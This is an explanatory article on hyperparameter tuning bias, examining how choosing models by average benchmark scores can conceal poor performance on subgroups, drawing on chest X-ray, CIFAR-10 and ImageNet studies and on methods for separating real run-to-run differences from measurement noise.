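# Hyperparameter tuning bias: how choosing models by benchmark scores can conceal poor performance on subgroups

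## What is hyperparameter tuning, and how can an average hide a failing group?

Hyperparameter tuning means choosing the settings that govern a model's training, usually by training many versions and keeping the one with the best score. Hyperparameter tuning bias is the risk that the chosen version does badly on some group without anyone noticing, because the score is an average over everyone. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, hypothesised that developers can tune models so heavily to benchmarks that they miss uneven performance across groups. The researchers offered this as an explanation for results on chest X-rays but did not test it directly.

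### How a search works

A neural network learns its parameters, often millions of numeric weights, from training data. Developers choose its hyperparameters before training starts, and training doesn't adjust them. Hyperparameters include the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), the number of epochs (full passes through the training data) and the strength of data augmentation (random flips, crops and other distortions of the training images). A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters. Developers also choose the architecture (the number and arrangement of the network's layers) in advance, and many hyperparameter searches include it.

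The training data can't settle these choices. As Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, point out, an algorithm that picked its own penalty strength by minimising its training loss would always take the weakest penalty on offer, whatever the data, which defeats the purpose of having one. So developers hold some data back. They train a model with each configuration on the training set, score each model on a validation set that it has not seen, and keep the configuration with the best score. In symbols, let $A(D, \lambda)$ be the model that comes out of training on data $D$ with configuration $\lambda$, and let $M$ be its error on the validation set $V$. The search looks for

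$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda} M(A(D, \lambda), V)$$

In the standard problem, $M$ returns a single number, though some searches optimize several at once. Anything about a model that doesn't change the value of $M$ has no influence on which model is selected.

Every evaluation of $M$ needs a training run, so searching takes a lot of computing time. Franceschi and colleagues report that training ResNet-50, a common image network, once on a small dataset takes more than two hours on a rented cloud machine. A developer can try every point on a grid, draw configurations at random, or use Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose what to try next. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. For each method, they drew 16 random configurations, chose the best on validation data, retrained it with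 three random seeds and reported the mean. (The seed controls the random elements of training, such as the order of the images.) AI agents now tune hyperparameters too, and the company Prime Intellect found them very good at it.

The winning configuration's validation score tends to overstate its performance, because it won partly by luck on those particular examples. An unbiased estimate needs a third portion of data, the test set, which played no part in the choice. But a test set only reveals a bad choice and doesn't prevent one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed large collections of past searches and found that in about 10% of cases the selected configuration performed worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

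People put up with all this because tuning can matter as much as a new model design. Franceschi and colleagues describe a study of product reviews in which carefully tuned logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% for one type of neural network.

Choosing a configuration is one part of model selection, which means deciding which trained model to report or deploy. A developer also picks a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), and Forde and colleagues note that developers often deploy one training run out of several.

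### Where the default settings come from

Few developers start a search from scratch. Google's tuning guide advises them to find a documented codebase for a problem as close as possible to their own, reproduce that model as a starting point, and use a popular optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights). This habit goes back to at least 2016, when *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* described a field with little guidance on settings, where researchers worked by trial and error and copied architectures that had done well in the ImageNet competition. So the defaults for image models come largely from work on two benchmarks, which are shared datasets on which researchers compare methods by a common metric.

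CIFAR-10, the smaller one, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The standard split has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, its makers built it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, and it later became a standard test of image classification. Researchers also used it early on to test automated tuning. Krizhevsky reports in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that a search over weight decay and other hyperparameters cut the test error from 18% to 15% with the architecture unchanged.

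CIFAR-10 is still used in thousands of research projects a year, according to *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024). The 94% in the title is a reported level of human accuracy and became the target of training-speed contests. The best result in 2011 was 80.5%. The standard split has no separate validation set, and in practice researchers use "validation set" and "test set" loosely. Jordan calls the 10,000 held-out images the validation set in one place and the test set in another.

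ImageNet is much larger. The name usually refers to the dataset from the annual recognition challenge, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Since 2012 this version has had 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class). All are photographs from Flickr and other search engines. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers normally report their results on the validation set, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*.

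*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann, 2021) calls ImageNet performance the de facto standard metric for developing convolutional networks, the main family of image models at the time. Its experiments, however, show that the best architecture depends on the dataset. Medical imaging researchers often repurpose models from general computer vision, according to *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024). *The Protocol Genome A Self Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers* (2025) reports that the leading medical pipelines usually start from network weights already learned on ImageNet.

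Borrowing a recipe is sensible enough, since medical datasets are often small and a new search takes many training runs. The pieces of a recipe also depend on one another. Google warns that changing the batch size (the number of examples the model processes per step) means retuning most of the other hyperparameters, which presumably encourages people to adopt the whole recipe. But the recipe was chosen for its average score on photographs of frogs, trucks and dogs, and that score doesn't measure how well the same choices work for different groups of patients.

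### What the average leaves open

A subgroup is a part of the data defined by an attribute, a label or both. Female patients are a subgroup, so are all the frogs in CIFAR-10, and so are female patients with a given disease. Average accuracy is the share of all examples that the model classifies correctly, and worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on whichever subgroup it handles worst. If the subgroups cover the data without overlapping, a simple identity connects the average to the groups:

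$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} w_g \, a_g$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the examples and $a_g$ is the model's accuracy on that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same formula, with shares from the training data, and acknowledges that the resulting average makes disparities between groups harder to see.

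Forde and colleagues illustrate the problem with CIFAR-10, treating each class as a subgroup that makes up 10% of the images. A model with 94% average accuracy might score 94% on every class, or it might score 100% on nine classes and 40% on the tenth, since 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. They call the second case pathological and say it need not occur in practice.

That 40% is the lowest the tenth class can score. If the average accuracy is $a$, a group that makes up a share $w$ of the data must score at least $1 - (1 - a)/w$, because the worst case is that all of the model's mistakes are in that group. At an average of 94%, a group that makes up half the data can't score below 88%, but the model could get every member of a group wrong if that group makes up 6% of the data or less.

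Shares that small are common. In the training data that Yang and colleagues assembled, the smallest subgroup makes up 1.2% of Waterbirds (birds against land or water backgrounds), 0.9% of CelebA (celebrity faces) and 0.3% of CheXpert (chest X-rays). A single ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation set. Some groups are missing entirely. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class in ImageNet's validation set contains only kayaks, so a model could fail on every real canoe without lowering its score on that class.

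Most models stay well above the worst-case floor, but large failures on small groups do happen. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes networks that are highly accurate on average but consistently fail on atypical groups. Yang and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 57.6% on CelebA and 41.7% on CheXpert for models trained in the standard way. Both tasks have two classes, so random guessing would get about 50%.

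So far this concerns a single model. Selection adds something, because a developer is comparing models, and the differences between the leading candidates are often tiny. Suppose a majority makes up 95% of the data and a minority 5%, and a search turns up two configurations:

| Configuration | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy | Errors per 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
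| A | 96% | 80% | 95.2% | 760 + 200 = 960 |
| B | 95.5% | 88% | 95.125% | 855 + 120 = 975 |

A developer who selects by average keeps A because it makes 15 fewer errors in 20,000. A makes 95 fewer errors on the majority but 80 more on the minority, where its accuracy is 8 points lower. The majority is 19 times as large as the minority (0.95 / 0.05), so one point of majority accuracy counts as much as 19 points of minority accuracy. A's half-point advantage on the majority would therefore outweigh any minority loss smaller than 9.5 points.

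The ranking also depends on the minority's share of the validation set. B would win if that share were 6%, and at 20% it would lead by 94.0% to 92.8%. A developer who validates on data with few minority examples and deploys where there are many can therefore pick the model with the lower average accuracy in use. If the shares match, B makes slightly more errors in total than A, and which model is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. A developer who sees only the averages, 95.2% and 95.125%, doesn't know about this tradeoff.

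In this example, the minority loses accuracy in exchange for a gain elsewhere. A small group's accuracy can also be left to chance. Jordan takes 0.14 percentage points as the typical standard deviation between CIFAR-10 runs that differ only in their seed. If A and B varied that much, and the developer trained each of them once, their order would reverse about a third of the time, so the seed would determine whether the minority got 80% or 88%. When many candidates have nearly the same average, selecting by it does almost nothing to favor those that perform well on a small group.

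### Measures for detecting disease

Accuracy can also mislead when the condition to detect is rare. Among the chest X-ray findings that Forde and colleagues analysed, edema (excess fluid) had a prevalence of only 3.5%, so a model that always predicted "no edema" would be 96.5% accurate without detecting a single case. Medical studies therefore often report the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that a model detects, which would be zero for this model. The difference in TPR between two groups, such as men and women with the same disease, is called the TPR disparity. It shows which group's cases the model misses more often.

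Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a positive. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate (the share of healthy cases the model wrongly flags) as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

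AUC works better than accuracy for rare diseases, but it is also an average, over pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If a minority makes up 5% of the sick patients and 5% of the healthy ones, pairs in which both patients come from the minority are 0.25% of the total, so a model could rank minority patients badly among themselves with almost no effect on the overall AUC. AUC also doesn't take the threshold into account, so two groups can have identical AUCs but very different TPRs when a hospital applies the same threshold to both.

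## What did the original study of chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 find?

Forde and colleagues argued that developers can introduce bias through their choice of which trained model to deploy, not only through biased data, which critics usually blame when an automated system treats groups unequally. To support this, they trained the same chest X-ray classifier 50 times and compared how well each copy detected disease in men and in women. The hypothesis about benchmark tuning came from a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, which they put in an appendix.

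### Fifty copies of one classifier

The classifier was CheXNet, which checks a chest X-ray for 14 findings (signs of disease such as edema, pneumonia or a mass). It is a DenseNet-121 network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on X-rays. A patient can have several findings at once. The rarest finding appeared in 0.21% of the test images.

Two members of the team had already run much the same experiment without looking at groups. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained CheXNet 50 times on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, holding out 22,433 for testing. Every run used the same hyperparameters and the same ImageNet weights, so the seed changed only the order of the training images. AUC varied little between runs, by 0.023 or less for 13 of the 14 findings when the highest and lowest runs were left out. But predictions for individual patients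 varied widely. One X-ray's predicted risk of pneumonia ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile of the test set, depending on the run, and an X-ray's highest and lowest ranks were 43 percentile points apart on average. AUC can stay steady despite these changes because one patient's fall in the ranking can offset another's rise.

In the 2021 study, Forde and colleagues tested whether such changes affect men and women differently. They kept only the findings with more than 50 test examples from each sex (presumably positive cases, since every X-ray is either a positive or a negative example of a finding). For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the training data. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate (TPR) and precision (the share of flagged cases that are real), so a high F1 requires catching most real cases without too many false alarms.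 They then applied each model's threshold to the test set and calculated the TPR for men and for women.

The AUCs of the 50 models differed by at most 0.0227 for any single finding, and that largest difference was for "mass". The largest TPR disparity between the sexes was 0.2892, which means that a model missed about 29 more cases per 100 patients with the finding in one sex than in the other. The disparity also depended heavily on the seed. For one finding, it varied by 0.2258 across the 50 models. A developer comparing these models by AUC would think them nearly interchangeable, and could easily deploy one with a much larger disparity than necessary.

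Disparities in chest X-ray models were already known. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) credits Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues with finding TPR disparities by sex, race, insurance and age in three public datasets. The original study's new result was how much a disparity could change when only the order of the training images changed.

These figures are extremes. The 0.2258 is the difference between the two most different models out of 50, on the most variable finding. If the disparities followed a bell curve, a range that wide would imply a standard deviation of about 0.05. Two models picked at random would then differ by about 6 percentage points on average, which is still a lot for a choice that most developers leave to chance.

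Unlike AUC, the TPR disparity depends on a threshold, and the researchers set a separate one for each model. Some of the tenfold difference between 0.0227 and 0.2258 may therefore come from changing the metric rather than from looking at groups. Comparing the disparity with the overall TPR would have separated these effects. When a group has only about 50 cases, each case changes the group's TPR by about 2 percentage points, so some of the variation in disparity could also be measurement noise, which *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

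### How people choose between models

The 50 X-ray models show that a developer has something to choose between, but nobody in that experiment actually chose. For evidence about human preferences, Forde and colleagues adapted an example from Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, who showed crowd workers three invented algorithms for predicting the risk of skin cancer:

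| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| A2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| A3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Most participants chose A1, which has the highest overall accuracy and the largest gap between the sexes. Forde and colleagues describe this as a choice of the "fairest" model, but Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was morally more desirable to deploy in real hospitals, and reminded participants that an error could severely affect a patient's life. In another version of the survey, about the severity of flu symptoms, participants gave less weight to accuracy. The survey therefore shows that people will accept some inequality in return for accuracy when lives are at stake, but not that they consider A1 fair.

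Their preference for A1 was also fairly reasonable. A1 is better than A3 for both sexes. The only tradeoff is with A2, which is one point better than A1 for women but seven points worse for men.

Forde and colleagues then changed the disease to breast cancer, which is far more common in women. Missing a cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, but accuracy counts both equally. Suppose 10 women in 1,000 have cancer. A1 makes 110 errors on those 1,000 women and A2 makes 100, but either algorithm could miss all ten cancers or none of them. If A2's extra percentage point of accuracy for women meant fewer missed cancers, it might be the better choice despite its lower average accuracy. The researchers advised looking at the types of error in each group before selecting a model.

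It's not clear that people would do this unprompted. In a separate experiment, Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly asked 100 crowd workers which of two equally accurate skin cancer algorithms was more discriminatory. The answers of 73% matched a preference for demographic parity, where the algorithm predicts cancer for the same share of each group, regardless of how many people in each group have it. Nobody's answers reliably matched a preference for equal false negative rates, where the algorithm misses the same share of real cases in each group. Equal false negative rates mean a TPR disparity of zero, so these participants paid little attention to the measure used in the X-ray study.

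The participants who chose A1 could see the accuracy for each sex, whereas a developer who selects by average score often can't, or doesn't look. The example therefore supports the argument that human preferences affect model selection, but it offers little evidence about whether benchmark tuning hides poor performance on subgroups.

### The appendix and the hypothesis

For CIFAR-10, Forde and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older 16-layer image network, and treated the ten classes as subgroups. Lowering the initial learning rate reduced accuracy on some classes by single-digit percentage points, compared with tens of percentage points on X-rays. They called this unsurprising because researchers use benchmarks like CIFAR-10 to design and tune off-the-shelf models like VGG-16, and nobody had put the same collective effort into tuning models like CheXNet. They hypothesised that heavy tuning to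 benchmarks can hide uneven performance across groups.

The hypothesis takes up a couple of sentences, and it combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

- An average score leaves subgroup results undetermined, so models with nearly the same average can treat groups very differently.
- Tuning to a benchmark makes models look unusually even on that benchmark.
- Benchmarks don't represent real tasks, so an even result on a benchmark is a poor guide to how even a model will be in use.

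The claim about averages is well supported. Arithmetic allows models with similar average scores to perform differently on subgroups, and the X-ray experiment found some that did. Later work found them elsewhere. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), led by Forde's co-author Cooper, reports that models with roughly similar overall error can have widely varying subgroup error rates, depending on their training data. Some of its models were worse for white people and others for non-white people. *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022) found that architecture and hyperparameters strongly affect fairness in face recognition. It questions the usual practice of choosing the most accurate model first and then trying to reduce its bias.

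The claims about tuning and about real tasks are meant to explain why results varied so much less on CIFAR-10 than on the X-rays. Testing whether benchmarks represent practical tasks would require many practical datasets, and this study had one. The tuning claim rests almost entirely on the comparison between the two experiments.

### Was the comparison fair?

The experiments differed in many ways besides the amount of tuning:

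| | Chest X-rays | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet | VGG-16 |
| What changed between models | Random seed | Initial learning rate |
| Groups | Men and women with the same finding | Ten image classes |
| Measure | TPR disparity at a chosen threshold | Accuracy on each class |
| Test examples per group | From just over 50 | 1,000 |

Any of these could have produced the contrast. The amount of tuning isn't in the table because the researchers didn't vary it. CheXNet lacked a comparable amount of tuning on X-rays, but it isn't an untuned network, since it starts from weights learned on one of the main benchmarks.

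In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues later trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 ten times with the same hyperparameters, much as the X-ray experiment did. Overall accuracy averaged 93.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. The standard deviation for a single class was up to four times as large, or about 0.7 points. If accuracy were normally distributed, that would give a range of roughly 3 points over 50 runs. CIFAR-10's classes are therefore fairly stable when the seed varies too, so the contrast with the X-ray results probably isn't explained by one experiment varying seeds and the other varying learning rates.

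Group size might explain the difference in stability. Zhuang and colleagues also used CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes and only 100 test images in each. Overall accuracy was again steady, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, but the standard deviation for a single class was up to 23 times as large, or nearly 6 points. That would give a range of about 26 points over 50 runs, slightly more than the largest range in the X-ray study. CIFAR-100 is also a popular benchmark, so popularity with researchers doesn't guarantee stable accuracy within groups.

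Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, found the same pattern with even smaller groups. They compared sets of 16 identical training runs and reported the largest differences. On CIFAR-10, with about 250 test images per class, accuracy on a single class varied by up to 12 points. On CIFAR-100, with 21 or 22 images per class, accuracy on bees ranged from 22.7% to 72.7%, while overall accuracy varied by only 2.8 points. Pham and colleagues argue, unconvincingly, that small class sizes can't explain such swings because the other classes are just as small. With 22 images, a single image changes a class's accuracy by 4.5 points, and among 100 such classes, one or two are likely to swing widely. CIFAR-100 is also harder than CIFAR-10, so it has more borderline images whose classification can change with a new seed. Small groups and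 difficult tasks are both plausible alternatives to the tuning explanation, and the chest X-ray study had both.

Accuracy on the images of one class is the true positive rate for that class, so the difference in metric matters less than it seems. But CIFAR-10 models predict the class with the highest of ten scores, so they have no threshold that could differ between them.

The choice of groups is probably more important. CIFAR-10's groups are the classes the network is trained to tell apart, and each class has the same number of images, so ordinary training directly rewards doing well on every class. Nothing in CheXNet's training rewards detecting disease equally well in men and women. A closer comparison would need groups within CIFAR-10 that cut across the labels, as sex cuts across disease.

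### Uneven groups inside CIFAR-10

Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022) created groups of this kind in *Better May Not Be Fairer*. They labelled all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by background colour, using seven colours and an "others" category, and called the result CIFAR10-B. They did the same for CIFAR-100. They chose the colour that covered the most area around the object. When two colours covered about the same area, they chose the one that appeared further away, so a can in front of a blue sky counts as blue.

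They then trained a ResNet-18 for 250 epochs. It reached about 95% accuracy overall and more than 90% on individual classes, but these figures hid much lower accuracy on some backgrounds, particularly for airplanes, birds and deer. The problem persisted with stronger data augmentation and when they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

Some of these subgroups are tiny, though. The test set contains four airplanes on a red background, seven on black, and four deer on red. One mistake on a group of four costs 25 points of accuracy, so the worst results may be partly bad luck. Chiu and colleagues also calculated a standard deviation across the backgrounds within each class, weighted by the size of each subgroup, and combined the classes into one figure of 2.24 points. Even if background made no difference, chance would produce a value above zero. For a class of 1,000 images with eight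 backgrounds and 95% accuracy on all of them, the expected figure is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(8-1)\times 0.95\times 0.05}{1000-1}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

So background seems to matter, but less than the worst subgroups suggest. Still, stable class accuracies don't rule out subgroup problems in CIFAR-10, because the classes are only one way to divide the images.

*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Ganesh, 2023) provides stronger evidence and comes closest to testing the hypothesis directly. It used a modified CIFAR-10 in which five classes were 95% colour images and 5% grayscale, and the other five were the reverse. Ganesh trained models with different seeds, learning rates, batch sizes, optimizers and types of data augmentation. Overall accuracy varied by 1.63 points across the models, while accuracy on the grayscale images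 in the mostly-colour classes, about 250 test images, varied by 11.16 points. The seed was the most consistent source of that variation, as in the X-ray experiment. CIFAR-10 had shown little variation in the VGG-16 experiment, but variation appeared here once there was a small group spanning several classes.

Ganesh found something similar with photographs of faces. Across 65 models that predicted gender, overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17%, a spread of 1.12 points. The spread was 3.24 points for Asian people, the smallest racial group in the data. For older Asian people, accuracy ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. These percentages match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so as few as five faces may account for the difference.

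Some indirect evidence supports the idea that tuning makes a benchmark look even. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), a model trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10 averaged about 78% accuracy, but its class accuracies ranged from 62.5% for cats to 91.4% for automobiles, even though the classes had equal numbers of images. The ResNet-18 that Chiu and colleagues trained had a much higher average and much more even class accuracies. But the two models differ in more than tuning, and some of the evenness follows from the higher average, which leaves fewer errors to distribute unevenly. Better data or a larger network could have the same effect.

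Ganesh varied the hyperparameters, but not how much they were tuned for a benchmark. No later study appears to have varied the amount of tuning while keeping the groups, their sizes and the metric fixed, so the claim about tuning remains untested.

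## Are the differences between training runs real or measurement noise?

The 50 chest X-ray classifiers seemed to differ in how well they detected disease in men and women. But a test set contains a limited number of patients, and two equally good models will rarely get the same score on it. If the differences were due to luck with those particular patients, choosing among the 50 models would not help future patients. The best evidence for this objection comes from the CIFAR-10 results in Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*.

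### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each duration that differed only in their random seed. At 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Some runs scored above 95%, which means they made over 10% fewer errors than average. A developer who saw this might reasonably train many times and keep the best network.

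To check whether the high-scoring networks were actually better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. A better network should beat the average on both halves. After 4 epochs of training, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this pattern had almost vanished. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half wasn't above average on the second.

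A network's accuracy on one test set can vary between training runs even when its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, hardly varies. The variance of true accuracy between runs is called the distribution-wise variance.

### Subtracting the noise

Nobody has an unlimited supply of images, but it's possible to estimate the distribution-wise variance from a single test set. Take one test image, $i$. Over many runs, the network gets it wrong in some share $\varepsilon_i$ of them, so each run is like tossing a biased coin, with variance $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Suppose the tosses for different images are independent, so that a run's mistake on one image tells you nothing about its other mistakes. Then the variance of the error rate on $n$ test images is

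$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Jordan calls errors independent when getting one image right makes a run neither more nor less likely to get another right. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

When errors are independent, no run is better than any other. Each one just wins different tosses, and on a large enough test set the wins would even out. A network that was really better would tend to get many images right together, which would push the variance above the formula's prediction. The distribution-wise variance is this excess, slightly rescaled:

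$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

The subtraction removes each image's own coin-toss variance and leaves only the covariances between different images. The formula needs the factor in front because there are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different images rather than $n^2$. Jordan proves that the estimator is unbiased, which means it is correct on average over random test sets.

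Test accuracy across the 64-epoch networks had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, very close to the 0.145 expected if errors on different test examples were independent. Jordan estimates that accuracy on the underlying distribution had a standard deviation of 0.033 points, so about 95% of the variance in test accuracy was noise. At 4 epochs most of the variance was real, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 on the underlying distribution. For 1,000 fully trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test set and 0.034 on the underlying distribution.

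This is strong evidence that the seed barely affects average accuracy in well-trained image classifiers. It is much weaker evidence about small groups, because the average can hide their variation as well as their errors. If a group makes up 1% of the data and accuracy on everything else is stable, an overall standard deviation of 0.033 points is consistent with a standard deviation of 3.3 points within the group. Jordan also searched all of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images and found only five whose errors departed from independence by 2 percentage points or more. But a real standard deviation of 3.3 points in a group would produce an average departure of only about 0.1 points per pair ($0.033^2 \approx 0.001$), which this search would miss.

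### How noisy is a small group's score?

The usual formula for the sampling error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a TPR of 50% on 50 cases, that's about 7 percentage points. For an accuracy of 94% on 1,000 images, the size of a CIFAR-10 class, it's about 0.75 points. A small group of patients can therefore look roughly ten times as unstable as a CIFAR-10 class, even if the models are equally consistent on both.

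However, this formula measures how much one model's score would change with a new sample of patients. The 50 X-ray models all faced the same patients. Obvious cases that every model detects, and hopeless ones that every model misses, contribute nothing to the differences between models. In the extreme, if every model detected the same 25 of 50 cases, all of them would score exactly 50% and there would be no run-to-run variation, though the sampling error would still be 7 points. On CIFAR-10, Jordan found that the usual formula overstated the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5. If that ratio held elsewhere, the noise would be:

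| Score | Test examples | Error over new samples | Noise between runs on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR of 50% | 50 | 7.1 points | about 4.5 points |
| Accuracy of 94% | 1,000 | 0.75 points | about 0.5 points |

A TPR disparity compares two groups, so it contains noise from both. With 50 cases of each sex, the noise between runs would be about $\sqrt{4.5^2+4.5^2} \approx 6.4$ points. The largest range that Forde and colleagues found implies about 5 points, so noise alone could explain it if that finding barely passed their minimum of 50 cases. With 500 cases of each sex, the noise would be only about 2 points, and most of the variation would be real. They don't report the number of cases for that finding or any test for noise. Because it was the most variable of several findings, it was more likely to be one with few cases.

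Each X-ray model had its own threshold, and lowering a threshold classifies many borderline patients as positive at once, so the errors aren't independent. A change in TPR caused by a shifted threshold is real and would recur with new patients. But if the shift affects both sexes about equally, it changes the disparity very little.

Noise also makes disparities look bigger than they are. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures exaggerate the gap between groups because they ignore the uncertainty in each group's score. If two groups each had 50 cases and a true TPR of 50%, their measured TPRs would still differ by about 8 points on average.

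### When the differences are real

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that well-trained networks are equally good. One was BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters. Jordan fine-tuned (further trained) BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The distribution-wise figures were 0.21 and 2.08, so the two models had similar amounts of noise, and nearly all of BERT-large's extra variation was real. Training BERT-large many times and keeping the best run would therefore help.

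Newer language models can vary even more. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), models trained with the same method but three different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Sampling new answers from a single trained model typically moved scores by only about 0.6 points. Choosing a different set of 500 problems would add more noise than that, but the sampling error would still be only about 2 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a milder case, in which training runs varied by about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote.

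Hyperparameters also affect how much runs differ. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of a series of learning rates. A rate of 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling it raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance rose fivefold. A poor learning rate or too few epochs left real differences between runs that a well-tuned recipe mostly removed, which gives some support to the idea that tuning makes benchmark results more stable. Jordan measured this only for overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether tuning also stabilises accuracy on small groups.

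The other exception was shifted test sets, where the images differ in kind from the training images. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on five sets:

| Test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (meant to match the original) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (includes many sketch-like images) | 0.181 points |
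| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

True accuracy on sketches varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.257 points, so a batch of 50 runs will usually include two networks that differ by more than a point. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set explained less than 1% of the variance on any of the three shifted sets, so a developer couldn't find the best network for sketches by comparing scores on photographs.

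### Is a rare subgroup like a shifted test set?

If a rare subgroup behaves like a shifted test set, then real differences between runs should be common in the groups that barely affect an average score. Jordan didn't test subgroups, so this is an inference. It is supported by the fact that a rare group has little weight in training, so models that fit the majority equally well can differ on that group. But members of a rare group do appear in the training data, whereas few sketches appear in ImageNet. Jordan cites a theory that runs diverge more on images unlike anything in the training data than on images that are merely less common there. On that theory, the divergence on a rare subgroup would be somewhere between that on ImageNet-V2 and that on ImageNet-Sketch, depending on how much the subgroup's members resemble everyone else.

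*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports tests of both situations in medical imaging. In one, the researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease and tested them on 287 images from a camera type missing from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test set, and the difference in sample size could not fully explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (agreement between predicted risks and actual rates of disease) on all four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

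In the other test, ten copies of a skin condition classifier were trained on images of every skin type. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. To check for noise, the researchers shuffled the skin type labels among the test images, creating random groups of the same sizes, and measured how much accuracy on those groups varied between copies. Accuracy on the 798 type IV images varied more than accuracy on nearly all of the matching random groups (p = 0.03). For types II, III and V, the variation was consistent with noise. This is weak evidence, because with four tests there's about an 11% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.03 or less by luck. Type IV also wasn't rare, since it made up almost 20% of the test set. Type V was rare, but it had only 109 images, so the test could have detected only a very large difference.

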